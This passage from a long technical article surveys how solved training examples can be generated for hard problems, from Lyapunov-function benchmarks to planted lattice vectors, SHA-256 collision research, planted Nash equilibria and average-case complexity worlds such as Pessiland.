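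*Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025) combines backward generation with a solver for border bases, which are related to Gröbner bases. The researchers scrambled a million border bases, ran an existing algorithm on the results, and recorded which of its late steps succeeded. A transformer then learned to predict which steps would succeed, so it assists the algorithm instead of replacing it.

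Some researchers look for Lyapunov functions without using solved examples. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) searches for a formula separately for each system, using points sampled along that system's paths.

Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, kept the backward data but changed what the network has to produce. Their model proposes only the terms of V, such as x², xy and y², and a standard optimization program then computes the coefficients. The model is Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose language model, which they trained on 30,000 solved examples. They then added 820 more, found by searching for terms on systems that the model had missed. Each method in their comparison had five minutes per system:

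| Method | Polynomial systems (of 400) | Other random systems (of 200) | Published systems (of 109) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOSTOOLS | 174 | not applicable | 68 |
| Findlyap | 92 | not applicable | 51 |
| 2024 transformer | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| 2024 transformer, coefficients recomputed | 176 | 87 | 59 |
| Qwen without extra training, whole function | 44 | 20 | 47 |
| Qwen without extra training, terms only | 79 | 47 | 78 |
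| Qwen trained on the 30,000 examples, terms only | 206 | 91 | 85 |
| SLyM | 218 | 108 | 92 |

SOSTOOLS solved nearly twice as many polynomial systems as findlyap, and more than twice as many as the 2024 transformer. The transformer's large lead in 2024 was therefore partly due to a weak baseline. The two tests differ because Fu and colleagues require V to work only within a given region, and they accept some functions after numerical checks without a full proof. Arithmetic errors caused much of the transformer's trouble, and recomputing its coefficients almost doubled the number of random systems it solved.

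Without any special training, the general-purpose model, Qwen, solved 78 of the 109 published systems when it only had to propose terms, compared with 59 for the 2024 transformer with the same help. On the 600 random systems, which came from the same families as the transformer's own tests, the transformer solved 263 and Qwen 126. Training Qwen on solved examples made by working backwards more than doubled its score on the random systems but added only seven published ones.

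Qwen's original training data may have included some of the published systems. Fu and colleagues reordered and rescaled the variables to test how much SLyM depends on how a system is written. It still solved 90 or 91 of the 109, which makes simple recall a less likely explanation. Qwen3.5-2B is very small by 2026 standards, so its scores probably understate what the leading general-purpose models can do on these problems.

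## Hash collisions and short lattice vectors, two total search problems

When a network finds no Lyapunov function for a random system, usually nobody can tell whether it missed one or the system has none. Total search problems remove that doubt because every instance has a solution, but this doesn't ensure that solved examples are easy to make. This section compares two total problems whose solutions exist for the same reason. A program can make almost perfectly representative solved examples of the first in a fraction of a second, but nobody has ever found a solution to the second.

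The pigeonhole principle guarantees that both problems have a solution. If 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, at least two share a hole. The principle doesn't identify the shared hole, and there are far too many holes to check each one when the pigeons are all 257-bit strings and the holes are all 256-bit strings.

### Classes built on existence proofs

Complexity theorists sort the problems in TFNP by the argument that guarantees a solution:

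| Class | Why a solution must exist | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPP | With more pigeons than holes, two pigeons share a hole | Find two inputs that a circuit maps to the same output |
| PLS | On a finite set, a search that improves at every step must stop | Divide people into two teams so that moving any one person doesn't reduce the total friction |
| PPAD | A path that starts somewhere and never branches, merges or loops must end somewhere | Find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game |

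A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, which may be random mixtures of actions, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each argument in the table gives a way to search, such as following the path to its end, but the search can take exponentially many steps.

PPP covers circuits with one fewer possible output than possible inputs, which may have only one collision. Its subclass PWPP covers circuits that shorten their input by at least one bit, so they have many collisions. Both problems in this section belong to PWPP. Fleming and colleagues note that PPP and PWPP have simple hard distributions if a random function is available, while the known hard distribution for PLS requires an elaborate construction.

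Each of these classes has a complete problem, one that every other problem in the class can be translated into. TFNP as a whole probably has none. Folwarczný and colleagues describe the nearest candidate, which is to find a satisfying assignment for a circuit promised to have one. Every total problem translates into it, because an instance x can be turned into a circuit that takes a proposed solution y and runs the verifier on x and y. But the candidate isn't total, because some circuits have no satisfying assignment and nobody knows an efficient way to exclude them.

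If NP equalled coNP, every unsatisfiable circuit would have a short proof that no assignment satisfies it. Finding either a satisfying assignment or such a proof would then be a complete total problem. Hubáček, Kamath and colleagues, in *On Average-Case Hardness in TFNP from One-Way Functions*, credit Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou with observing that TFNP is unlikely to have complete problems unless NP = coNP. Papadimitriou responded by defining classes such as PPP and PPAD, in which the form of each instance guarantees that a solution exists.

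### Short vectors, planted in a random matrix

In the first problem, A is a matrix with n rows and m columns of numbers modulo a prime q. The task is to find a non-zero vector z, with every entry −1, 0 or 1, such that Az = 0 modulo q. The integer vectors that A sends to zero modulo q form a regular grid of points called a lattice, and z is an unusually short vector in it.

An example with q = 17, 2 rows and 10 columns shows why a solution exists. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vectors with entries 0 and 1, but only 17² = 289 possible results. Two of the vectors must therefore give the same result, and their difference is a solution.

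To plant a solution, a program chooses z first, fills in all but one of the columns at random, and computes the remaining one. The computed column can be any column whose entry in z is non-zero. With four columns and z = (1, −1, 0, 1), for example, the program might draw (3, 12), (9, 5) and (14, 2) as the first three. The fourth must be the second minus the first, which is (6, −7), or (6, 10) modulo 17.

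Every z is a solution for the same number of matrices, so choosing z uniformly makes each matrix A appear with probability proportional to N(A), its number of solutions. How much this distorts the distribution depends on how widely N(A) varies across matrices.

1. For the 10-column case, there are 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 candidate vectors. Each solves a uniformly random A with probability 1/289, because the column at a non-zero entry makes every result equally likely. The average of N(A) is therefore 59,048/289, or about 204.
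2. If z is a solution, so is −z, so the candidates form 29,524 opposite pairs. Vectors from different pairs are not multiples of each other modulo 17, which makes the events that they solve A independent, taken two at a time.
3. The variances of the pairs therefore add up. The number of pairs that solve A has variance 29,524 × (1/289) × (288/289), or about 102. N(A) is twice that number, so its variance is four times as large, about 407, and its standard deviation is about 20.
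4. The distance from the uniform distribution is half the average of |N(A)/204 − 1|. An average deviation never exceeds the standard deviation, so the distance is at most ½ × 20/204, or about 0.05.

A model that solves 90% of planted matrices therefore solves at least 85% of uniformly random ones. For other sizes, the same calculation gives

d ≤ √( q^n / (2 · (3^m − 1)) ).

Each extra column divides this bound by about √3, so with 20 columns it is 0.0002. The pigeonhole argument applies when 2^m exceeds q^n, and the bound is then at most about √(½ · (2/3)^m), or one in a billion for 100 columns. So for large matrices, having enough columns to guarantee a solution also guarantees that planting is nearly unbiased.

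### How hard the planted matrices are

A representative generator can still produce easy problems. A computer can try all 59,048 vectors in the toy case almost instantly. When q = 3, every number is −1, 0 or 1 modulo 3, so Gaussian elimination solves the problem whenever there are more columns than rows.

The problem can also be easy when the matrix is very wide. Suppose q = 4 and there are (n + 1)² columns, divided into n + 1 groups of n + 1. In each group, elimination modulo 2 finds a selection of columns whose sum is even in every row. After these sums are halved, a second elimination finds a selection of groups whose halved sums add up to an even number in every row. The columns selected in those groups then add up to a multiple of 4 in every row.

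Good evidence suggests that the problem is hard for a larger q and fewer columns. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that, for suitable sizes, an efficient algorithm for random matrices would approximately solve certain problems in every lattice, including the hardest. A model that did well on the planted matrices would therefore be a major mathematical discovery.

To save space and time, deployed systems replace uniformly random matrices with ones built from blocks in which each column is a shifted copy of the one before, with a sign changed. Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 exploits this kind of structure. It takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), where n is now the block size, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's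 lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only for extremely large blocks, while the standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest standard versions.

Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. So the case for hardness is now stronger for uniformly random matrices than for the structured ones people use in practice.

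Planting can also supply much more than one solution per matrix. In 1999 Ajtai showed how to generate a nearly uniform matrix together with a full set of short vectors, called a trapdoor. Daniele Micciancio and Chris Peikert published a simpler method in 2012:

1. Draw a random matrix B and a matrix R of small numbers.
2. Take a fixed matrix G whose columns contain powers of two. For one row and q = 17, G is (1, 2, 4, 8, 16).
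3. Let A consist of B followed by G − BR.

To solve Az = v for any target v, the program writes v in binary, which gives a vector x of zeros and ones with Gx = v. It then outputs Rx followed by x. This is a solution because BRx + (G − BR)x = Gx = v. A program that has R can label any number of targets this way, though the entries of Rx can be somewhat larger than 1. Some digital signatures use this method with R as the private key, since A looks like a random matrix without R.

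### SHA-256, where nobody has a solved example

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits and processes each block of a message in 64 steps. Its users rely on collision resistance, which *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) defines as the infeasibility of finding two different inputs with the same hash.

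SHA-256 alone is a single function, so finding a collision in it is a single instance. A two-line program that prints a collision certainly exists, even though nobody knows how to write it. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway discussed this awkward fact in 2006 as a matter of "human ignorance". A family of instances needs a key. Let

H_k(x) = SHA-256(k followed by x),

where the key k has 256 bits and the message x has 512. An instance is a key, and a solution is a pair of different messages with the same hash. The verifier computes two hashes and compares them.

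Every key has at least about 2^767 solutions, because the 2^512 messages share 2^256 hashes, and an average of 2^256 messages per hash makes at least that many colliding pairs. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the number of solutions also varies very little between keys, with a standard deviation of about 2^−383 of the average by the same calculation as for matrices. If anyone could plant solutions, the resulting distribution of keys would therefore be almost perfectly uniform.

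A program that starts from the solution, a pair of messages, must then find an instance, a key under which they collide. A random key works with probability 2^−256, and there are only 2^256 keys, so about 37% of message pairs have no suitable key. Starting from the solution is harder than solving a given instance, because trying keys takes about 2^256 attempts, whereas finding a collision for a given key takes only about 2^128.

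The short-vector problem is also a collision problem. Multiplying vectors of zeros and ones by A is a hash function with A as its key, and two colliding inputs differ by a short vector. This hash function uses only addition and multiplication, so the program can solve for a missing column of A with one subtraction. SHA-256 passes the key through many rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations, and nobody knows how to work back through them.

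### A limit on any generator

Solved examples provably cannot be efficiently generated if we replace SHA-256 with a random oracle, an idealized function whose output on each new input is an independent, uniformly random string. Suppose an algorithm computes t hashes, choosing each input by any method.

1. Repeating an earlier input reveals nothing, so assume that all the inputs are different.
2. When the algorithm computes hash number i, it has at most i − 1 earlier hashes to match. The new hash is uniformly random, so it matches one of them with probability at most (i − 1)/2^256.
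3. Adding these probabilities for i = 1 to t gives t(t − 1)/2^257, which is less than t²/2^257.

The algorithm could also output a pair without having hashed both inputs, but this is one blind guess and adds only 2^−256 to its chance of success. A machine that computed 10^21 hashes per second for a year would have about a 1 in 2 × 10^20 chance of finding a collision.

The bound holds even if the algorithm chooses the keys as well as the messages, because pairs of hashes under different keys don't count as collisions. It therefore applies to generators as well as solvers, and no efficient generator could be expected to output even one solved example, for any key. The stock-example generator fails too, because nobody has a stock example. Training on a verifier has the same problem, since a model that never finds a collision never earns a reward.

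### What attackers have found

SHA-256 is a fixed program, so an attacker can look for weaknesses that a random oracle doesn't have. Researchers broke its predecessor, SHA-1, this way. Cimpanu's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* dates the theoretical break to 2005 and the first real collision to 2017. Marc Stevens and colleagues found that collision with about 2^63 hash computations, which took 6,500 years of CPU time and 110 years of GPU time. On a random oracle with SHA-1's 160-bit output, the same number of computations would have had only about a one in 30 billion chance of finding a collision.

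The 2017 SHA-1 collision immediately gave everyone unlimited solved examples. The two colliding files leave SHA-1 in the same internal state, so adding the same text to the end of both gives another collision. But all these examples begin with the same two files, and they are useless for a version of SHA-1 that puts a key before the input. A different key changes the internal state from the start, so an attacker would need another 2^63 computations for each key.

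Attackers of SHA-256 work on versions with fewer than 64 steps. They choose two messages with a small difference and trace how the difference spreads and, with luck, cancels out. Li et al. (2025), in *Practical Collision on SHA-512*, list practical attacks on 27 steps in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. Progress then sped up:

- In February 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, presented a theoretical attack on 37 steps. The record for such attacks had stood at 31 since 2013. They automated the search for places where differences cancel, which earlier researchers had done by hand.
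- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, raised the record for practical attacks from 31 steps to 35.
- In June, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, reached 38 steps at a cost of 2^104.3, about 14 million times cheaper than a generic search but still far beyond any computer. They put the cost of a 36-step collision at 2^58.1, less than that of the 2017 SHA-1 collision. Their method didn't work on 39 steps of SHA-256.

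The best published attack falls 26 steps short of the full SHA-256 function, and nobody has published a collision for the full function. No published information links the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 to SHA-256.

Attackers get further if they may also choose the internal state in which the hash function starts. Alamgir and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to find a 38-step collision of this kind, and others have reached 39 steps, but no one has come close to 64. If the key set the starting state, such an attacker would be choosing the instance along with the solution, which is a form of planting.

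The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't threaten SHA-256 either. A logical formula for a collision has fewer than a million variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm is an exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses.

*Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) argues that hash functions will resist AI better than structured lattices because hash functions contain fewer patterns. Ben-Sasson runs a company whose technology uses hash functions, and the article offers no evidence from attacks on them. The 2026 records came from automated searches that found quite a few patterns in SHA-256, but no known pattern extends through all 64 steps.

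### What matters instead of totality

Belonging to the same class as hash collisions doesn't make a problem equally hard to plant. Hubáček and colleagues describe a problem in PPP that is ideal for planting. Take a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that produces each n-bit string from exactly one input. Given a string y, define a circuit

C(x) = f(x) ⊕ y,

where ⊕ flips the bits of f(x) wherever y has a 1. The task is to find either two inputs that collide or an input for which C outputs all zeros. There are no collisions, so the only solution is the x with f(x) = y. Drawing x uniformly makes y exactly uniform, as with discrete logarithms.

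The program must be able to build an instance around a chosen solution, and the solutions must be spread evenly over the instances. Totality guarantees neither property. One-way permutations and random matrices have both, while hash collisions have only the even spread. Random 3-SAT, which isn't a total problem, has formulas that are easy to build around a solution, but the number of solutions varies greatly from one formula to another.

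Having many solutions does no harm by itself. Large matrices have exponentially many, and planting works better on them than on small ones.

### Planting equilibria in random games

Nash equilibria are a good test because every game has one and planting one is easy, but different ways of planting produce very different games. Suppose two players each have ten actions, so the outcomes fill a table of 100 cells, and every payoff is an independent random number.

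In the simplest kind of equilibrium, called pure, each player always plays one action. A cell of the payoff table is a pure equilibrium if its payoff to the first player is the highest in its column and its payoff to the second is the highest in its row. A program can plant one by filling the table at random, picking a cell, and swapping into it the first player's highest payoff in that column and the second player's highest payoff in that row.

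Each cell is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/10 × 1/10, so a random game has one on average. Planting therefore multiplies a game's probability by its number of pure equilibria. It never produces games without a pure equilibrium, and it produces every other game at least as often as uniform sampling would, so its distance from the uniform distribution equals the share of games without one. This share is 32.8% for ten actions and approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as the number of actions grows. Rejection sampling can correct the overweighting, because counting pure equilibria takes only one pass through the table, but it can't produce the missing games.

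A program might instead draw two random mixtures that use all ten actions. It would then add a constant to each of the first player's rows so that all ten actions earn the same against the second player's mixture, and adjust the second player's columns in the same way. Neither player could gain by switching, so the mixtures would be an equilibrium.

But few random games have an equilibrium like this. For each player, there is normally just one list of ten weights that makes all the opponent's actions equally good, and it's a valid mixture only if all the weights have the same sign. If the payoffs are distributed symmetrically around zero, every pattern of signs is equally likely, so the signs all match with probability 2/2^10, or 1 in 512. They match for both players in only 1 game in 262,144. The planted games are therefore at a distance of at least 0.999996 from random ones, even though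 the program can build them instantly and every game has some equilibrium.

Mixing all the possible types of equilibrium in the right proportions would make the generator complete, but the distribution would still be biased because some games have more equilibria than others. With two actions each, 7/8 of random games have one equilibrium and 1/8 have three, for an average of 1.25. Planting gives the games with one equilibrium 1/1.25 = 80% of their proper probability, so the distance is 7/8 × 0.2 = 0.175. In larger games the average number of equilibria grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.33 for each extra action, as Andrew McLennan and Johannes Berg calculated in 2005.

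Planting is unnecessary for random games. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that a large random game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. A program can quickly check every combination of two actions per player (2,025 combinations when each player has ten actions). A solver can therefore label most of the target distribution directly.

Games that are hard to solve are more difficult to generate. In *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?*, Rosen, Segev and Shahaf wrote that nobody knew how to generate instances of PPAD-complete problems that defeat the known heuristics, although no algorithm was known to be fast on all instances. The best candidates for hard instances at the time came from obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can extract its secrets.

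Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen used obfuscation to hide a very long path. Each point on the path consists of a position number and a code determined by a secret key. The obfuscated program gives the next code only to someone who has the current one, so anyone without the key has to walk the whole path to find its end. The person who built the path can compute the last code directly from the key. Planting the solution again gives a solved example of a PPAD problem that should be hard if the obfuscation is secure.

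When Rosen and colleagues wrote their paper, attacks had just broken many of the proposed obfuscation methods. Rosen and colleagues proved that if hard PPAD instances are built from more standard tools instead of obfuscation, such as collision-resistant hash functions, and the construction uses those tools only as black boxes, the instances must have a nearly exponential number of solutions. The hidden-path instances have exactly one solution. Researchers have since built hard PPAD instances from other assumptions, including a strong version of the assumption that learning with errors is hard. Translating any of these instances into a game gives a highly structured payoff table that looks nothing like a random game's.

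## Hypothetical worlds in which hard solved examples cannot be made

Every hard solved example described so far relies on a one-way function, built from multiplication, modular powers, lattices or obfuscation. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds that might be ours, and in one of them nobody can make hard solved examples.

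Impagliazzo explained the worlds with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In a well-known anecdote, a teacher tells Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Gauss answers almost at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss in front of the class. To do this, Grouse needs a hard solved example, meaning a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can present afterwards.

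| World | What holds there | What Grouse can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing, because Gauss quickly solves any problem whose answer the class can check |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | Find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, but only after searching for a week |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Pose problems that Gauss can't solve, without being able to solve them either |
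| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Pose hard problems and present the answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Agree on a hard problem and its answer with a favourite pupil, in front of Gauss, without Gauss learning the answer |

In Algorithmica and Heuristica, a fast solver can label almost any collection of instances that a program can draw, so solved examples are plentiful and there is little need to train on them. In Heuristica, however, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose each problem arises from the solution to the previous one, so the time to think it up includes all the earlier work, and solving it takes twice that time. The total time then triples with each problem, and after ten problems it is 59,049 times what the first one took to think up.

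Impagliazzo thought the real world was closest to Cryptomania, because RSA seemed secure. He also warned that no candidate for public-key cryptography would remain if factoring and discrete logarithms became easy. Lattices have since provided other candidates, so even a complete break of RSA would not rule out Cryptomania. Nobody can rule out Algorithmica either. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

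### Invulnerable generators

*On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990; first presented in 1988) makes Grouse's requirement precise. In the paper, a generator is α-invulnerable if every efficient adversary who sees only the instance fails to find a solution with probability at least α, for infinitely many instance lengths. One use is proving identity. An authority publishes a formula and secretly gives a user an assignment that satisfies it. The user can later prove knowledge of a satisfying assignment without revealing it. An impostor would have to find a satisfying assignment, though not necessarily the same one.

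A generator that plants solutions isn't necessarily invulnerable. A majority vote solves planted 3-SAT if there are enough clauses. Abadi and colleagues also discuss subset sum, in which a program draws random numbers, secretly selects some of them and publishes their total. If the numbers are large enough, lattice reduction almost always finds a selection with that total.

Hard solved examples exist exactly when one-way functions do. If one-way functions exist, applying one to a random input gives a hard instance, and the input is its solution.

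For the other direction, take a generator that turns random bits r into an instance x and a solution y, and let g(r) be the instance alone. This function is easy to compute. If an adversary could invert it, they could take x, find bits r′ with g(r′) = x, and run the generator on r′ to get a solution y′ to x that the verifier accepts. So if the instances are hard to solve, g is hard to invert. In planted 3-SAT, for example, the random bits encode the hidden assignment and the choice of clauses, so any bits that reproduce the formula reveal a satisfying assignment.

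So far g is guaranteed to resist inversion on only a fraction α of its outputs. A standard construction by Andrew Yao fixes this by applying g to many independent inputs. If an adversary inverts g 99% of the time and treats 2,000 copies separately, its chance of inverting all of them is about two in a billion. Yao proved that attacking the copies together doesn't help much.

Abadi and colleagues proved that if any problem in NP has an invulnerable generator, satisfiability has one too. They also showed how to make a generator more secure by running a known adversary on its instances and discarding those the adversary solves. Each round doubles the odds that an adversary fails, so ten rounds can raise the failure rate from 1% to about 91%. Because this filtering changes the distribution of instances, it works for proving identity but not for matching a target distribution.

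### From a solver to a generator, and back

A solver can serve as a generator. If a program can draw instances from the target distribution and the solver succeeds on a fraction 1 − ε of them, the distribution of solved examples is within distance ε of the target. Each solved example takes 1/(1 − ε) draws on average.

The argument also works in reverse. If no efficient generator comes within ε of the target, no efficient solver has a failure rate of ε or less. This holds however the solver was obtained, even if it is a network trained on a verifier without any solved examples. So if representative solved examples provably can't be generated efficiently for a target that a program can sample, no kind of training will produce an efficient and accurate network for it.

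Turning a generator into a solver requires the absence of one-way functions. Let the generator's instances lie within distance δ of the target, and again let g(r) be the instance that it makes from random bits r. If g isn't one-way, an efficient inverter finds suitable bits for all but a small share η of the generator's instances. One can make η as small as one over any polynomial by allowing more running time. To solve an instance x, run the inverter to get bits r′, run the generator on r′, and output the solution it gives. This fails on at most a share η of the generator's own instances. Moving to the target adds at most δ, so

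failure rate on the target ≤ δ + η.

With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the solver fails on at most 6% of target instances.

A generator can be useful even if its instances are far from representative of the target. If an inverter fails on a fraction η of the generated instances, it fails on at most c · η of the target instances, where c is the domination factor. For Kalai's uniform integers and RSA numbers, c was about 3.3 million. Without one-way functions, an inverter that failed on one in 330 million of Kalai's integers would factor at least 99% of RSA numbers. The running time stays polynomial as long as c is polynomial.

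Yes/no labels need more care, because there may be no verifier to catch a wrong one. Suppose the generator mislabels a share β of its examples. An inverter that returns arbitrary bits that produce x might disproportionately return those that lead to wrong labels. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved that without one-way functions, one can choose almost uniformly among all the bits that produce x. If γ is the error in that choice, the label is wrong with probability at most β + γ on the generator's instances and at most δ + β + γ on the target.

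In a world without one-way functions, a search problem whose instances a program can draw has a representative generator of solved examples if and only if an efficient solver handles nearly all of those instances. This equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. Discrete logarithms, for instance, have a perfectly representative generator but no known efficient solver on ordinary computers.

### Either one-way functions or hard total problems

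In Pessiland, Grouse can't know the answers to his hard problems, but he might want to be sure that they have answers. Otherwise Gauss could fail because there was nothing to find. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, showed that Grouse can always be sure of this, by proving that if NP is hard on average, then either one-way functions exist or some total search problem is hard on average.

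The proof uses interactive puzzles, in which a challenger and a solver exchange messages and anyone can then efficiently check whether the solver has won. Efficient solvers almost never win, but a solver with unlimited time almost always does. In the puzzles used here, the challenger's messages are just random strings.

Consider a puzzle in which the challenger sends one message, the solver replies, and a solver with unlimited time can always win. This is a hard total search problem in which the challenger's message is the instance, the winning reply is the solution, and every instance has a solution. The proof builds such a puzzle in three steps.

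Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) proved in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly* that if an NP problem is hard on any distribution that a program can sample, some NP problem is hard on uniformly random instances. The challenger can therefore send a batch of random instances and ask for solutions to, say, a third of them. A solver with unlimited computing power nearly always succeeds, but a batch may by chance contain too few solvable instances.

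A method that Martin Fürer and colleagues published in 1989 removes the risk that the solver gets a challenge with no answer. The solver first commits to a list of shifts s₁, …, s_k, and then the challenger sends a random string r. The solver has to answer one of the strings r ⊕ s₁, …, r ⊕ s_k, where ⊕ again stands for flipping bits. Suppose that at most a quarter of all N-bit strings have no answer. If the solver picks N shifts at random, the probability that none of the shifted strings has an answer is at most 4^(−N) for any given r. There are 2^N possible strings r, so the expected number for which this happens is at most 2^(−N), which is less than one. Some list of shifts must therefore work for every r, and an unlimited solver can find that list and always win. Choosing the shifts raises an efficient solver's chance of winning by a factor of at most k, because each r ⊕ s_i is itself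 a uniformly random string.

**The challenger goes first.** In a search problem, the instance has to come before the solution, so the challenger sends many random strings at once. The solver replies with one list of shifts and an answer for each string. The list that works for every string still exists, so every instance has a solution. But an efficient solver can now choose its shifts after seeing the strings, which might make cheating easy.

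László Babai and Shlomo Moran had used the same reversal for games in which even a cheater with unlimited computing power almost always loses. After enough repetition, hardly any set of strings has a winning reply, even if the cheater can choose any first message. That counting argument doesn't work for puzzles, because winning replies always exist and are only hard to find. Hoeteck Wee described an interactive protocol that the reversal makes insecure, under standard hardness assumptions. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that the reversal is safe if there are no one-way functions.

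Suppose an efficient attacker A wins the reversed puzzle with probability ε. One can then build an attacker B that wins the earlier puzzle, in which the shifts come first:

1. B makes up a set of random strings and runs A on them. If A wins, B sends A's shifts to the challenger.
2. The challenger sends a random string r.
3. B looks for another set of made-up strings that includes r and on which A wins with the same shifts. A's answer for r is then the answer B needs.

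In the third step, B has to invert a function that takes a set of strings, A's random bits and a position i, and outputs A's shifts and the string at position i. B inverts this function on the shifts it sent and the r it received, which is possible if no function is one-way.

The inverter is only guaranteed to work on outputs that the function would typically produce, and in those outputs the shifts may depend on the string. A lemma by Ran Raz bounds this dependence. If one conditions ℓ random strings on an event of probability q, a randomly chosen one of them is within about √(log(1/q)/ℓ) of uniform. If the list of shifts takes up n bits, then for typical lists the relevant event has probability at least ε/2^(n+1). With n = 1,000, ε = 1/1,000 and ten million strings, this bound is about 0.01. Such a B would contradict the hardness of the earlier puzzle, so the attacker A can't exist and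 the reversed puzzle is a hard total search problem.

In 2017, Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev reached hard total problems from the same starting point, but they needed an extra assumption about very strong pseudorandom generators. Their approach fixes a suitable list of shifts in advance, and the assumption provides a way to compute one. They could drop the assumption if the verifier was allowed a built-in list for each instance length. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam do not need to fix the list in advance because they make it part of the solution.

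Strengthening the theorem by deriving a hard total problem from one-way functions as well is probably difficult. Daniel Simon proved in 1998 that no construction using a one-way function only as a black box yields collision-resistant hash functions. Researchers conjecture that no such construction yields any hard total problem, and Folwarczný and colleagues ruled out a large class of constructions that call the function only once.

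The theorem also has a technical weakness. It assumes an NP problem that is hard at all sufficiently large instance lengths. But it guarantees only that the total problem is hard at infinitely many lengths, which could be so far apart that nobody would ever encounter one.

### Total problems without a representative generator

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's theorem and the conversion of generators into solvers together determine what Pessiland implies for training data. The argument assumes a strict version of Pessiland, in which every efficiently computable function has an inverter that works at all sufficiently large lengths, because the problem must be hard at the same lengths at which the inverters work. A variant of the theorem then gives a total problem that is hard at all sufficiently large lengths, meaning that efficient algorithms solve only a vanishing share of its uniformly random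 instances.

Suppose this problem had an efficient generator within distance δ of uniform. Inverting the generator would solve at least a 1 − δ − η share of the instances. Since no efficient algorithm solves more than a vanishing share, δ must be close to 1. Nearly all the generator's output would then come from a set of instances that uniform sampling almost never produces. The factor c would also have to grow faster than any polynomial.

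This is a much stronger limit than Yehuda and colleagues' theorem about NP-hard decision problems, which allows for a generator that misses only a tiny share of instances. Here every instance has a solution that anyone can check, yet any efficient generator misses almost the whole target. Training on a verifier can't produce an efficient solver either, because none exists.

### Learning is easy without one-way functions

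Machine learning would work very well in Pessiland, apart from the shortage of solved examples. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that without one-way functions, a single method, which they called universal extrapolation, can predict the output of almost any efficient process, even an unknown one.

The method is based on a hypothetical general-purpose computer that runs for T steps on random bits. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the observed data x. The method predicts whether the next bit is 1 by comparing M(x followed by 1) with M(x). If a program of p bits describes the true process, the random bits begin with that program with probability 2^(−p), so M(x) is at least 2^(−p) times the true probability of x. The total prediction error is therefore at most about p bits more than that of someone who knows the process.

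Computing M exactly would require checking exponentially many programs. But in a world without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert the general-purpose computer. It finds random bits that would have produced the observed data, and running the computer further on those bits shows what might come next. Impagliazzo and Levin state that one can estimate M(x) to within a factor of 1 + ε, except with a probability proportional to ε.

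Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, worked out the details and extended the method to labelled examples. Their learner comes within ε of the error rate of the best prediction rule, even if no rule fits the labels perfectly. It needs on the order of s/ε² examples, where s is the number of bits of hidden information behind them, and no learner can manage with substantially fewer. With s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples, up to a constant factor. They call Pessiland "a wonderland for machine learning" and suggest renaming it Learnabilica.

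The guarantee covers only examples that an efficient process could have produced from the hidden information. It doesn't cover labels from an exponentially slow solver, so labelling a few hard instances by brute force and having the learner solve the rest might not work. In Minicrypt, by contrast, hard solved examples are plentiful, but efficient learners can't use them.

### Attempts to rule out Pessiland

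Ruling out Pessiland requires proving that hardness on average implies one-way functions. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) reduced this question to how accurately one can estimate the length of a program. Given labelled examples from an unknown source, the task is to tell whether some program of s bits predicts nearly all the labels or no program of up to σ · s bits does noticeably better than guessing. A larger σ makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

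The result depends on ℓ, the number of bits of advice a sampler needs to produce each example. The advice may depend on the sampler's random choices. For instance, a completely random function that assigns a 0 or 1 to each n-bit string takes 2^n bits to describe, but a sampler that has drawn a string x needs only one bit of advice to output x with its correct label.

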